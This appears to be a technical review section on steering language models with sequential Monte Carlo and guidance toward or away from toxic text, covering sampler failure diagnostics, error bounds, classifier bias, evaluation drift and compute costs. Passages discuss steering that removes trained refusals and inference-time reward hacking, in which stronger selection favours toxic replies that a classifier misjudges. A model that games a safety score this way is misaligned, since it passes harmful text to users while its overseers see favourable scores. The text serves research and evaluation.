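The safety-aware denoiser is not SMC. It is single-path guidance with a list of 500 to 1,000 unsafe example texts in place of a classifier. At each early denoising step, the program averages the words of these examples, giving more weight to the examples that best fit the partly written text. It then moves the model's predictions away from that average:

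guided(token) ∝ p0(token) · [p0(token) / p_unsafe(token)]^β

The exponent β is larger when the examples fit better. The ratio serves a similar purpose to the anti-expert in DExperts, but doesn't require training a second model. In their main experiment, Yusuf and colleagues reduced the unsafe rate from 38.4% to 32.6% on MDLM and from 19.8% to 14.8% on the base version of LLaDA. Beyond a certain strength, the benefit levelled off and could reverse.

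On the instruction-tuned LLaDA, the method cut refusals of harmful WildJailbreak requests from 87.4% to 6.6%, but the share of successful attacks hardly changed, going from 4.6% to 4.2%. Steering may thus replace a trained refusal with some other answer that the judge rates as harmless, an effect that experiments on base models would not reveal.

The second set of SMC results is the comparison by Xu and colleagues from the previous section, in which SMC raised the non-toxic rates of Dream and LLaDA by 11 or 12 percentage points. Xu and colleagues selected their 1,024 prompts by how toxic an unsteered continuation was, so the prompts are a stress test. If the base model's reported rate comes from those same continuations, some of every method's gain is regression to the mean, because a second sample from the base model would also be less toxic on average.

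The SMC setting was fairly mild. Xu and colleagues tried strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 2 for language tasks, whereas several experiments that raised toxicity used 10. From the settings that kept perplexity within 1.5 times the base model's, they chose the one with the highest non-toxic rate on development prompts. A wider search might have found a stronger setting within that limit.

Simple alternatives again do better on running time. For 64 continuations, the base model took about 21 seconds with either network, while SMC took 107 seconds with Dream and 1,098 with LLaDA. The ratios are rough because batch sizes differed, but the base model could generate about five Dream continuations in the time SMC takes to produce one. If every prompt had Dream's average toxic rate of 46.5%, at least one of the five would be non-toxic 98% of the time. This figure would be lower if the toxic rate varied between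 prompts, but it would have to fall by about 32 percentage points to match SMC's non-toxic rate of 65.6%.

COFFEE, Xu and colleagues' own method, is not SMC either. For toxicity, its compiled objective is a weighted list of phrases of one to four tokens, learned from labelled text. Such a list cannot be used to distinguish an insult from a sentence about the word "idiot", so COFFEE may outperform SMC partly by avoiding sensitive vocabulary.

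Guidance toward non-toxic text can also make a model's output toxic more often. GILC, which corrects the model's predictions with sampled reward estimates, raised LLaDA's non-toxic rate from 43.3% to 67.8% but lowered Dream's from 53.5% to 42.6%.

### Other methods on left-to-right models

For autoregressive models, the evidence on lowering toxicity comes from methods other than SMC, much of it on GPT-2. *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025) reports less toxic text than its baselines on 1,000 prompts, with similar fluency. One classifier steers the text, and Perspective API scores its toxicity. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* compares its method with two earlier ones, SASA and RAD, in which a higher strength setting lowers toxicity but raises perplexity.

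*Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) collects older results for GPT-2 Large, including methods that retrain the model:

| Method | Type | Chance of at least one toxic text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts | steering | 0.128 | 32.4 |
| MuCoLa | steering by sampling | 0.088 | 29.9 |
| PPO | retraining | 0.044 | 14.3 |
| Quark | retraining | 0.035 | 12.5 |
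| DPO | retraining | 0.026 | 21.6 |

Retraining looks clearly better, but the rows may not be comparable. The collection lists 0.254 for unsteered GPT-2 Large, less than half of the 0.520 that Liu and colleagues measured, while its figures for DExperts, GeDi and PPLM match theirs exactly. The rows probably come from different experiments, perhaps with different versions of Perspective API. Still, someone with one fixed constraint and access to the weights could retrain the model instead of steering every text.

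### Finding rare bad outputs on purpose

Raising toxicity is also useful for testing a model before release. A failure that occurs in one in a million replies would occur about 1,000 times in a billion replies, but an ordinary test of a few thousand replies would almost certainly miss it. The experiments that raise toxicity are direct evidence of how well the method works for this purpose.

With a hard cut-off, Z is the probability that the model produces a text of the forbidden kind, and SMC estimates Z as a by-product. If that probability is one in 100,000, estimating it to within about 10% by sampling from the model and counting would take roughly ten million texts. With a proposal that produces such texts often enough to give an effective sample size of 10% of N, about 900 weighted texts would give the same precision.

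A proposal that produces only one kind of bad output will usually give an estimate of log Z that is too low, and repeated runs may all give similarly low estimates. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues compare the lower bound on log Z from ordinary runs with an upper bound. They get the upper bound by placing one exact sample from the target among the particles and keeping it through every resampling step. If the two bounds are close, the estimate is good. The exact sample is hard to obtain when such texts are rare.

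Developers can also train a model to avoid the outputs the sampler finds. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* uses a learned proposal to find low-reward outputs, then trains the model to make them less likely. Compared with other reinforcement learning methods, this gave a better balance between average performance and the probability of bad outputs, and in some cases more resistance to adversarial prompts. The experiments are a proof of concept, but they suggest that a sampler of toxic text could be used to reduce toxicity without running SMC for every user.

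Zhao and colleagues warn that better control over generation can also "magnify harms in the hands of malevolent users", specifically those with access to a model's weights. They still expect the benefits for evaluation and steering to outweigh the misuse.

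## Detecting and repairing sampler failures

A failed particle sampler usually still returns fluent text, so detecting the failure requires logging the weights, each particle's ancestor and the scores of the finished texts.

### Degenerate weights

Weights degenerate when a few particles hold nearly all of the total. Small differences compound over a long text, and a high target strength magnifies them. Suppose the base model writes eight complete texts with constraint scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and each gets the weight φ^α:

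| α | ESS | Share of the largest weight | Weighted mean φ | Different texts left after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 12.5% | 0.463 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 6.19 | 24% | 0.597 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 4.35 | 37% | 0.685 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 2.48 | 58% | 0.784 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 1.37 | 84% | 0.864 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 1.04 | 98% | 0.896 | 1.1 |

The last column is an average for eight independent draws with replacement. Raising α from 8 to 16 increases the mean score by only 0.032, because the best available text scores 0.9, and the resulting sample is mostly copies of that text.

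When a run degenerates, the ESS keeps falling between resampling steps and the largest normalized weight approaches 1. Resampling earlier helps, and a lower α or a proposal closer to the target makes the weights less uneven in the first place.

Another repair is to raise the target strength gradually. The sampler behind *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* does this with an exponent on the model's own probabilities, which grows in a straight line over the first part of the text and then stays constant. For toxicity, the same idea gives

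incremental weight = [p0(new token | prefix) / q(new token | prefix)] · ψ(new text)^α_t / ψ(old text)^α_(t−1)

where α_t is the strength at step t. The final target stays the same if each step divides by exactly the factor that the previous step used, and the last step uses φ^α. The ramp should end well before the text does. Otherwise, most of the unevenness arrives when there is no text left to grow from the survivors.

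### Collapse onto one ancestor

Resampling evens out the weights by copying particles, so it can hide a loss of variety. This loss occurs even when no particle is better than another. If eight particles always have equal weights and the sampler resamples them with independent draws after every token, all eight descend from a single original after 13.6 rounds on average. A 50-token text would almost always end with one surviving opening, chosen by chance.

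ESS does not reveal this loss, so *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* tracks the number of original particles that still have descendants and the number of different complete texts at the end. A program can count the surviving original particles by labelling each particle at the start and copying the label at every resampling step.

Someone who needs only one text per run can tolerate some collapse late in the text. An early collapse is worse, because the whole run then depends on one opening that the sampler selected with little information. Any collapse is a problem for someone who wants all N texts.

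An ESS threshold and systematic resampling both prevent losses when the weights are nearly equal. Lee and colleagues go further with partial resampling, in which only the particles with the highest and lowest weights take part:

1. Select the quarter of the particles with the highest weights and the quarter with the lowest.
2. Replace these with draws from the selected half, in proportion to their weights.
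3. Give each replacement the average weight of the selected half.
4. Leave the other half alone, with their old weights.

In the eight-text example at α = 4, partial resampling involves only the texts scoring 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. On average, 5.7 different texts survive, compared with 3.1 after full resampling. The ESS rises from 2.48 to 5.66, while full resampling would raise it to 8. The weights therefore stay somewhat uneven, and the final draw has to use them.

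Anyone implementing this should check step 2, because Lee and colleagues' pseudocode sums over all the particles when it draws replacements. Following it literally would reduce the expected weight of the best text in the example from 0.58 to 0.47 and give the difference to the middle group, which changes the target.

Lee and colleagues demonstrated the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images, where a collapse is easy to see. They asked for the digit 4, using guidance at β = 1 as the proposal and α = 3 for the target. Without partial resampling, all 16 particles ended as the same image. With it, the sampler produced varied 4s. Independent guidance samples were also varied, but a few showed the wrong digit.

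That comparison shows only one batch per method. Lee and colleagues also ran the sampler repeatedly with 5 to 100 particles and had a classifier check the digits. Partial resampling gave higher accuracy, with less variation between runs. All their text experiments use partial resampling, so they do not show how much it helps for text.

Chopthin, a resampling rule that Gandy and Lau published in 2016, limits how uneven the weights can be without making them equal. It computes a threshold from the current weights. A particle whose weight is below the threshold survives with probability equal to its weight divided by the threshold, and if it survives, the rule raises its weight to the threshold. The rule leaves medium-weight particles unchanged and splits heavy ones into several lighter copies.

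In Chopthin, the user sets the largest allowed ratio between two output weights. A ratio of 5.83 guarantees an ESS of at least 13.17 with 32 particles. In the example at α = 4, the text scoring 0.4 holds 2.3% of the weight. Systematic resampling would keep it 18% of the time, and Chopthin would keep it 45%.

*Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* tested the rule on 15 combinations of model and reasoning benchmark. In 13 of them, the rule increased the share of problems for which at least one final particle was correct. Combined with a vote among the distinct texts, the rule matched or improved final accuracy in 14. A vote on the answer has no obvious equivalent for toxicity. If the sampler instead draws its output by weight, it will seldom return the low-weight texts that Chopthin saves, unless their weights rise later.

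### Deleting texts that would have ended well

The sampler can lose the harmless sentence that starts "The word 'idiot' comes from" before finishing it. If the prefix score is low at that point, resampling probably removes the particle, and no later score can restore it. The ESS still looks healthy after this loss.

Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, study this failure in mathematical reasoning. Their scorer is a process reward model, a network that rates unfinished solutions. For a sample of problems, they compared its ratings after 1,000 tokens with how often the solutions turned out to be correct. The ratings were consistently too high.

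If every particle's score is too high by the same factor, that factor cancels out in the weights, so the damage must come from differences in score that the early text does not justify. The sampler in this study also multiplies each particle's weight by a score at every step without dividing out the previous one, so early mistakes count repeatedly, as in the sad-story program.

A low ESS near the start is the warning sign, when the text so far gives little indication of how it will end. Giannone and colleagues also monitor the variance of the weights and their normalized entropy, −Σ w·log w / log N, which is 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when one particle has all the weight. In their runs, a higher ESS was associated with more correct answers.

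Their main repair, entropic annealing, flattens the resampling probabilities when the ESS is low. It makes each probability proportional to exp(score / temperature), with

temperature = (N / ESS) · (1 − t/T)

at step t of T. If the ESS is 2 out of 8 a quarter of the way through, the temperature is 4 × 0.75 = 3. A particle that would have been 100 times as likely to survive as another is then only 4.6 times as likely. The formula alone would make resampling extremely greedy near the end, where the temperature approaches 0. Giannone and colleagues avoid this by applying it only in the first half of the text and only when the ESS is at most N/2, so the temperature never falls below 1.

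Flattening the resampling probabilities also changes the target distribution unless the weights correct for it. If particle i has normalized weight w_i and the sampler picks it with probability a_i on each of N draws, each copy should get the weight w_i / (N · a_i). The sampler makes N · a_i copies on average, so their expected total weight is still w_i.

The second repair uses a one-step lookahead. Before resampling, every particle generates one more step, the reward model scores it, and the sampler multiplies the particle's weight by that score and discards the extra step. This adds a generation step per particle at each resampling, but on one benchmark it matched annealing alone with a quarter to half as many particles.

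On AIME 2025, a set of 30 hard competition problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model with up to 12,000 tokens per answer solved 26.6% with the ordinary sampler and 38.9% with annealing, a difference of about four problems. With 4,000 tokens, annealing did slightly worse than the ordinary sampler, at 18.9% compared with 20.0%. In another comparison on the same problems, averaged over 2 to 32 particles, the ordinary sampler solved 18.6%, annealing 20.8%, and annealing with look-ahead 23.0%.

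Giannone and colleagues write that annealing helps most with few particles, but their results are mixed. On AIME 2024, the ordinary sampler scored higher than the annealed one with both of the older models they tested, using an average weighted toward small particle counts. They also acknowledge that annealing can soften overconfident scores but cannot fix a scorer that is consistently wrong.

By contrast, in the maths experiments of Golowich and colleagues, with the same reward model, sharper scores often did better despite larger divergences. Sharper scores make the sampler delete more aggressively. They suspect that this removes wrong partial solutions more effectively. AIME solutions have about ten times as many steps as Math500 solutions, so an early mistake can do damage over many more rounds. Flattening is therefore a repair for long texts with unreliable early scores and may not be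 a good default.

To check whether a toxicity sampler resamples too early, one can switch resampling off, let every particle finish, and compare the early scores with the final ones. If particles with low early scores often end with a high φ, resampling should start later.

### A target the proposal cannot reach

Resampling can only choose among texts that the proposal has generated. In the eight-text example, no target strength could raise the mean φ above 0.9. When the target favors texts that the proposal almost never produces, raising α makes the weights more uneven without improving the output much.

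One sign of sampler failure is that the best score in the run stops rising as the target strength α increases, and barely changes when N doubles. Another is a loss of fluency, as in the runs of Lee and colleagues at high guidance strengths. If fluency drops, the guidance strength β should be lowered, even if α stays the same. If the base model rarely writes acceptable text, the sampler needs a better proposal or a milder target.

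### Two conditions for success

The error bound from the section on running the sampler, √(H² · C · (1 + D) / N), holds under two conditions that Golowich and colleagues identify. Here Ψ is again the twist, including the target strength, and Ψ* is the optimal twist.

1. Coverage: after any prefix, the target gives no next token more than C times its probability under the base model.
2. Score accuracy: at every length h, the χ² divergence from the target's prefixes to the distribution proportional to p0 · Ψ is at most D.

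For a text of H tokens, an error of at most ε therefore requires no more than H² · C · (1 + D) / ε² particles.

For toxicity, Ψ* is at most 1, so C is at most 1 / Ψ*(prefix) for the worst prefix. Under a hard cut-off, if the worst prefix has a 1% chance of an acceptable ending, C can be as high as 100. Golowich and colleagues also prove a version that allows rare exceptions to the coverage limit.

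The divergence in the second condition has a convenient form:

χ² = (average of Ψ/Ψ*) · (average of Ψ*/Ψ) − 1

Both averages run over prefixes of texts from the target. If Ψ is twice the correct value everywhere, the result is 0. If it is twice the correct value for half of the prefixes and exact for the rest, the result is 1.5 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.125, and the bound requires only 12.5% more particles.

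Early deletion corresponds to a few prefixes with scores that are far too low, which can make the χ² divergence enormous. A second theorem deals with this case:

error ≤ H · √(M · C / N) + Σ share_h(M), summed over the steps h before the last

Here share_h(M) is the share of target texts whose prefix of length h the score underrates by a factor of M or more. The sampler can therefore still work when a few prefixes are badly underrated, but for a fixed M, adding particles does not reduce their contribution to the bound.

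The required number of particles N grows more slowly with the length H if the sampler sometimes rejects a whole run and starts again, as described earlier. If the scores are never wrong by more than a factor of K in either direction, N needs to grow only in proportion to H, up to a logarithmic factor, and the remaining error falls exponentially with N. The required number also includes a factor of K⁴, which is already 81 for K = 3.

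Some dependence on length is unavoidable for any method that chooses survivors without using scores from later steps. Golowich and colleagues prove that log H / (4 log log H) particles are too few for long enough texts, even with C = 2 and scores that are always within a constant factor of the truth. At 10,000 tokens, this expression is about 1, so the result matters more for theory than for choosing N. But it suggests that looking ahead, as Giannone and colleagues do, is worth studying.

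Golowich and colleagues tested the sampler on a known target. The base model and the target were the same language model with different prompts, so the ratio of their probabilities gave the ideal prefix score exactly. With 32 particles and texts of 32 or 64 tokens, the sampling error rose as coverage or score accuracy got worse. The bounds are very pessimistic, because the sampler made good use of the scores even though the measured divergences were far larger than the number of particles, N.

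The same task is a useful software test. Z is exactly 1 there, so a correct program's estimates of Z should average 1.

### Why perfect scores are not enough

Even with perfect scores, SMC can need many particles. Golowich and colleagues prove this with a language of two tokens, 0 and 1, which the base model draws with equal probability. Each 1 doubles the text's score, so under the target distribution each token is independently a 1 with probability 2/3.

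The sampler draws N tokens at each step, gives each 1 twice the weight of a 0 and resamples. With one particle, the output contains a 1 half of the time. With eight, the probability is 0.647, still below 0.667. Over 900 tokens, the output would contain about 583 ones on average instead of 600, while the natural standard deviation of the count is only 14. The proof gives

error ≥ c · min(1, √H / N)

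for some constant c, so N must grow at least as fast as √H to keep the error small.

The shortfall arises because the sampler divides each weight by the total, so each particle's chance of survival depends on what the others draw. If many particles draw a 1, the total is large and each 1 gets a smaller share. If all of them draw a 0, the output is 0, whatever probability the target assigns to 1.

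To remove this dependence, Golowich and colleagues add rejection sampling. At each step, the program does the following:

1. Pick a prefix at random from the current set.
2. Draw the next token from the base model.
3. Accept the longer prefix with probability Ψ(new prefix) / (η · Ψ(old prefix)).
4. Repeat until there are N accepted prefixes.

The constant η must be at least the largest possible ratio of the two scores. In the example, η is 2, so the program accepts every 1 and half of the 0s. The accepted token is a 1 with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3, even when N = 1.

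The error bound for this version is Σ √χ² / √N, with one χ² term per step, and it is 0 when the scores are perfect. If every χ² is at most 1/H², a constant number of particles is enough at any length. The program makes on the order of N · H · η attempts, so a single token that could raise the score a hundredfold slows the method at every step. A smaller η would save time, but the program would then accept such tokens too rarely.

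### Bounds on log Z from both sides

The conditions above refer to quantities that are usually unknown for a real toxicity target. Zhao and colleagues instead certify a sampler with the pair of bounds from the previous section, both computed from its own estimates of Z:

average of log(estimate) over ordinary runs ≤ log Z ≤ average of log(estimate) over runs that contain an exact target sample

The gap on each side equals a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the sampler's complete runs, including every token and resampling choice, and ideal runs. The divergence for the single returned text can't be larger. If the two bounds are close, the distribution of the returned text is therefore close to the target in both directions of the divergence, even though Z is unknown.

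In the upper-bound runs, resampling always keeps the exact sample and may also duplicate it according to the weights. The other N − 1 particles run as usual.

This sample has to come from the target because the upper gap measures what the sampler misses. Ordinary runs cannot reveal a region that the proposal never reaches, but an exact sample falls in each region with the probability the target assigns to it. If the program used one of its own outputs instead, the result might not be an upper bound.

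In the two-token example at α = 4, with guidance as the proposal and no resampling, log Z is −1.15 and the bounds are:

| N | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.37 | −0.97 |
| 4 | −1.20 | −1.11 |
| 16 | −1.17 | −1.14 |

With four particles, the width is 0.09, which is an upper bound on the sum of the two divergences between the returned text and the target. The actual sum is 0.02, so the certificate is valid but loose.

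Exact samples take a lot of computation to produce for provocative prompts and strict targets, where a certificate would be most useful. One option is to certify the program at a milder α, then increase α step by step and check whether the gap between the bounds grows. A good result at the milder setting doesn't guarantee one at the final setting.

### A high effective sample size with the best texts missing

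In the two-token example, four particles that all started with B had a perfect ESS. A bad proposal can make most runs turn out this way. Suppose the proposal starts with A only 1% of the time but draws the endings correctly. The weights then correct for the rarity of A, so a text starting with A gets a weight of 25.04 and one starting with B gets 0.065.

With eight particles, 92% of runs contain no A. In those runs, all eight weights are equal, the ESS is at its maximum of 8, and the program returns a mildly rude text with φ = 0.6. Under the target distribution, 79% of texts start with A. Repeating the run is a weak check because most runs give the same estimate of Z, 0.065, when the true value is 0.315. The rare runs that do contain A have an ESS of about 1, so they look like the faulty ones.

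The two-sided bounds show the problem here: at −2.42 and 0.45, they are much too far apart to certify anything. Without an exact sample, a user can still run a more varied proposal, such as the base model, alongside the usual one. If either run produces a sudden large weight, or a clearly higher average of log(estimate), the other has probably missed something. This comparison cannot detect texts that both proposals miss.

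## Measuring toxicity, fluency and computing cost

A sampler can pass every check in the previous section and still return toxic text, because those checks compare its output with a target distribution that includes the toxicity classifier's mistakes.

### How a higher target strength favors the classifier's mistakes

Suppose a base model writes three kinds of reply to a prompt. Harmless replies make up 90% and get φ = 0.95. Openly abusive replies make up 9% and get φ = 0.05. The last 1% are contemptuous but politely worded, and the classifier wrongly gives them φ = 0.99. An exact sampler produces the following:

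| α | Mean φ | Share of replies that are really toxic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.869 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 0.946 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 0.950 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 0.951 | 1.7% |
| 50 | 0.953 | 8.0% |
| 100 | 0.966 | 40.7% |

Raising α first removes openly abusive replies. Raising it further mainly favors replies scoring 0.99 over replies scoring 0.95, and the higher-scoring ones are toxic. The mean steering score φ rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect this toxicity.

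*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls this a winner's curse, because the best score among many candidates is often an overestimate. The paper states that as selection gets stronger, true quality either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once, as it does in the table. This theorem is too broad as written, because true quality could reverse twice if harmless texts had scores in two separate bands with toxic texts between them. The paper's method for finding the best setting requires someone to label a sample of texts with their true quality.

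Capping the score limits the damage. If the program treats every φ above 0.95 as 0.95, the toxic share in the example stays near 1.1% however high α is. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tested caps in guided decoding. Without a cap, a higher reward strength raised the average reward, but the method's win-or-tie rate, as judged by GPT-4, fell below 40%. A tight cap prevented this drop.

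Generating more candidates can have the same effect as raising α. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) generated 256 replies to each of 714 adversarial prompts. They discarded the replies that Llama Guard 3 rejected and returned the remaining reply that a separate reward model ranked highest. Another classifier judged 9.1% of the returned replies unsafe with one candidate per prompt and 13.4% with 256.

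With a different reward model, the unsafe share fell to 6.8% at 256 candidates. The candidates and the filter were the same, so the difference came from how each reward model ranked the unsafe replies that passed the filter. The experiment tested only complete replies generated independently. Wachi and colleagues suggest that steering during generation may amplify filter errors more strongly, but they did not test this.

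### Scores, held-out classifiers and human ratings

The mean toxicity score can hide rare but severe failures. A hundred texts that all score 0.116 have the same mean as 98 texts at 0.10 and two at 0.90. The share of texts above a cut-off reveals the two bad ones, but it can exaggerate small changes. A method that moves texts from 0.52 to 0.48 reduces the share above 0.5 without any change a reader would notice. Reporting the mean along with the shares above 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 makes both problems easier to spot.

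A held-out classifier can detect overfitting to the steering classifier, and in the experiments that raise toxicity it usually gave lower toxicity rates than the steering classifier did. However, it cannot detect mistakes that both classifiers make, which are likely if they were trained on similar comments. Hartmann and colleagues describe an extreme case where researchers used Perspective API to filter training data, label examples and then grade the resulting models, so a model that had learned Perspective's mistakes would get a good grade. The open classifier Detoxify is not a fully independent check either, because its training data comes from public competitions run by Jigsaw, which developed Perspective.

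Human readers can recognize politely worded contempt, but they must rate many texts to measure rare failures. A study needs about 2,300 texts per method to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% toxicity rate from a 1% rate. Using provocative prompts reduces that number, but the result then applies only to such prompts.

Toxicity ratings also depend on who the raters are. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews a 2022 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues in which raters with more racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. In an earlier experiment, raters were less likely to label a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect. A useful human evaluation therefore includes raters who know the dialects involved, shows all raters the prompt but not which method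 produced each text, and reports how often raters disagree.

### Dialect and mentions of minority groups

Classifiers have long mislabeled some harmless speech as abuse. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic.

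Two studies from 2021 found similar problems. Thiago Dias Oliva and colleagues found that many prominent drag queens' Twitter accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists, partly because the classifier scored friendly mock insults as if they were sincere. Paul Röttger and colleagues tested four models on harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, and the models classified only about 18% to 40% of them correctly. The same models handled harmless profanity almost perfectly, so strong language in general did not cause the errors.

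These errors can also make a detoxified model worse for the people it should protect. Hartmann and colleagues cite 2021 research showing that toxicity filters remove a disproportionate amount of minority groups' language from training data. A model trained on the remaining text is worse at understanding and writing that language.

Steering with SMC does not retrain the base model, but it can still suppress harmless dialect in the output. Suppose a classifier gives a harmless sentence φ = 0.95 in standard English and φ = 0.6 in a dialect. If the base model finds both equally likely, the standard version is about 6 times as likely as the dialect version under the target distribution at α = 4, and 99 times as likely at α = 10. A better sampler would only reproduce these ratios more accurately.

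Recent classifiers still have these problems. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, from a keyword list to two current guard models, on harmful texts and harmless texts that resemble them in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the system separated the two kinds of text less accurately than individual native speakers did. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and romanized Hindi. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, apparently a moderation vendor, so an independent replication would be useful.

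Classifiers also miss abuse in languages they handle badly. Perspective gave one abusive Hindi word a toxicity score of 0.10 but scored the same insult in English at 0.97. Steering with those scores would do little to suppress the Hindi insult.

Before steering with a classifier, one can run it on harmless texts in several dialects to see whether dialect affects its scores. *How AI Fails* (2025) sets up such a test with 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English. Pairs of sentences with the same meaning in different dialects would isolate the effect of dialect better, because tweets from different people also differ in subject. After steering, one can count how often the output mentions minority groups. A sharp drop suggests that the sampler is filtering out mentions of these groups instead of abuse.

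### Perspective API and published scores

Many published toxicity results use scores from Perspective API, which will close at the end of December 2026, so later work won't be able to measure toxicity on the same scale. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or higher quotas after February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another service.

The scale had already changed several times. Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers and did not announce every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored old texts with the service. The number of RealToxicityPrompts prompts counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper gives 49%. Rescoring also changed 24 positions in a ranking of 37 language models, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place.

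Rescoring the same texts a few months later lowered the average worst-case toxicity of UDDIA, a detoxification method, from 33.2% to 23.6%. A researcher who scored a new method in 2023 and copied UDDIA's published figure could therefore have reported a large improvement that came entirely from changes in the scoring service. Rescoring also changed the order of the methods, with UDDIA looking more toxic relative to the others than before.

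Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of each text, or roughly 100 tokens of English, so the score for a longer text doesn't reflect the rest of it. Perspective's published documentation doesn't mention this limit.

Published Perspective scores are comparable only if the service scored all the texts at about the same time. For older results, the best solution is to obtain the generated texts and rescore them all with one fixed classifier. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, but nobody will be able to score new text on the same scale.

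For new work, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers with a fixed version. OpenAI's moderation service has the same weakness as Perspective, because the model behind its "latest" label can change. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take their definition of harm from a prompt, so a study that uses them should publish the prompt and the model version.

### Perplexity and variety

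Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a reference model assigns to the tokens in a text. If every token has probability 0.05, the perplexity is 20. If half of the tokens repeat earlier phrases and have probability 0.9, the perplexity falls to 4.7. Repetitive or bland text can therefore get a better (lower) score than a lively, well-written reply.

A legitimate change of style can raise perplexity. In a hostile comment thread, the reference model may assign a calm answer a lower probability than an insult. Ordinary sentences in a dialect that is rare in the reference model's training data will also have high perplexity.

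Perplexity also depends on the reference model, and even with the same reference model, baselines can differ greatly between papers. Measured with GPT-2 XL, unsteered MDLM text had a perplexity of 121.1 in Ou and colleagues' experiments and 85.3 in Yadala Chanchu and colleagues' experiments. Both groups generated passages of 100 tokens, though with different numbers of denoising steps. The gap of about 36 is larger than any change in perplexity that SMC with eight particles caused in Ou and colleagues' comparisons, so a table should not combine perplexities from different papers.

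A better reference is the base model's acceptable output. On prompts where such output is common, rejection sampling can draw texts exactly from the target distribution. If the SMC texts have much lower or higher perplexity than these samples, or less variety, the sampler is probably responsible. If the two sets match, any difference from the unsteered model comes from the choice of target.

A low share of distinct words is a useful warning sign of repetition, but the share also falls as texts get longer, because common words recur, so comparisons need texts of equal length. Clumsy text can also look varied. In Ou and colleagues' main comparison, the method with the worst perplexity had the highest share of distinct words. Variety should be measured across independent runs as well as within them, because particles from one run may share an opening.

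### What eight particles cost

Suppose a left-to-right model has to write a 200-token reply. Guidance runs a conditional model of the same size alongside the base model. SMC draws from the base model and has a classifier score each particle every 20 tokens. Assume that one token takes 20 milliseconds per model for a single text and 25 milliseconds for a batch of eight, and that scoring a batch takes 10 milliseconds. Leaving out the time to read the prompt, the costs are:

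| | One guided text | Best-of-8 | SMC with 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model passes, counted per text | 400 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Texts scored by the classifier | 0 | 8 | 80 |
| Total time | 8.0 s | 5.0 s | 5.1 s |
| Delay before the first word | 0.04 s | 5.0 s | 5.1 s |

On an idle GPU, SMC finishes sooner than guidance here, because generating eight texts at once takes little longer than generating one. On a busy server, other users could use that capacity, so the number of passes matters more, and guidance needs only a quarter as many. With the same 1,600 passes, one could generate four texts with guidance and keep the least toxic. A fair test should compare SMC with that option and with rejection sampling, which needs only 200 passes when the first text is acceptable.

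Guidance can display each word as soon as the model generates it, while best-of-8 can't display anything until all eight texts are finished. SMC can safely display an opening early only if every particle shares it, because otherwise the sampler might return a text that starts differently.

Memory use grows with text length, because Llama 3.1 8B stores about 128 KiB of intermediate results per token at 16-bit precision. Eight texts of 200 tokens take up 200 MiB, while the model's weights take up about 16 GB. Guidance with a second model of the same size would need another 16 GB, far more than the texts. At 32,768 tokens each, however, the eight texts would take up 32 GiB, or less if they shared some of their text.

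For diffusion models, classifier calls can take up most of the compute. With N particles, T denoising steps and J predicted clean texts per score, SMC needs N · T model passes and N · T · J classifier calls. Eight particles, 100 steps and four predicted texts therefore require 800 model passes and 3,200 classifier calls. Best-of-8 uses the same number of model passes but only eight classifier calls. Matching methods by model passes alone can give SMC a large advantage, because its extra classifier calls aren't counted.

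### Trimming the guidance schedule

The sampler can skip scoring and resampling at some steps and let the particles follow the base model instead. *Value-Informed Schedule Trimming for Accelerated Sequential Monte Carlo Guidance in Discrete Diffusion* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) introduced VISTA, a method for choosing when to score and resample.

VISTA runs the full sampler a few times and records the average twist Ψ at each step. For any proposed schedule, it gives each skipped step the average Ψ from the last guided step before it, then adds up these values. For a given number of guided steps, it chooses the schedule with the highest total. The reasoning is that particles already likely to meet the constraint can go without guidance for a while with little harm to the results.

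The text experiment used eight particles, 100 denoising steps and a gradient proposal to steer MDLM toward toxic text, at a target strength of 5. The last column shows the share of texts that were both toxic and distinct from the others.

| Guided steps | Schedule | Time per run | Toxic and distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Every step | 204.2 s | 1.00 |
| 15 | VISTA | 38.2 s | 0.99 |
| 15 | Evenly spaced | 44.9 s | 0.94 |
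| 15 | Within the last fifth of the run | 34.1 s | 0.58 |
| 10 | VISTA | 28.3 s | 0.95 |
| 10 | Evenly spaced | 30.9 s | 0.94 |
| 5 | VISTA | 17.6 s | 0.81 |

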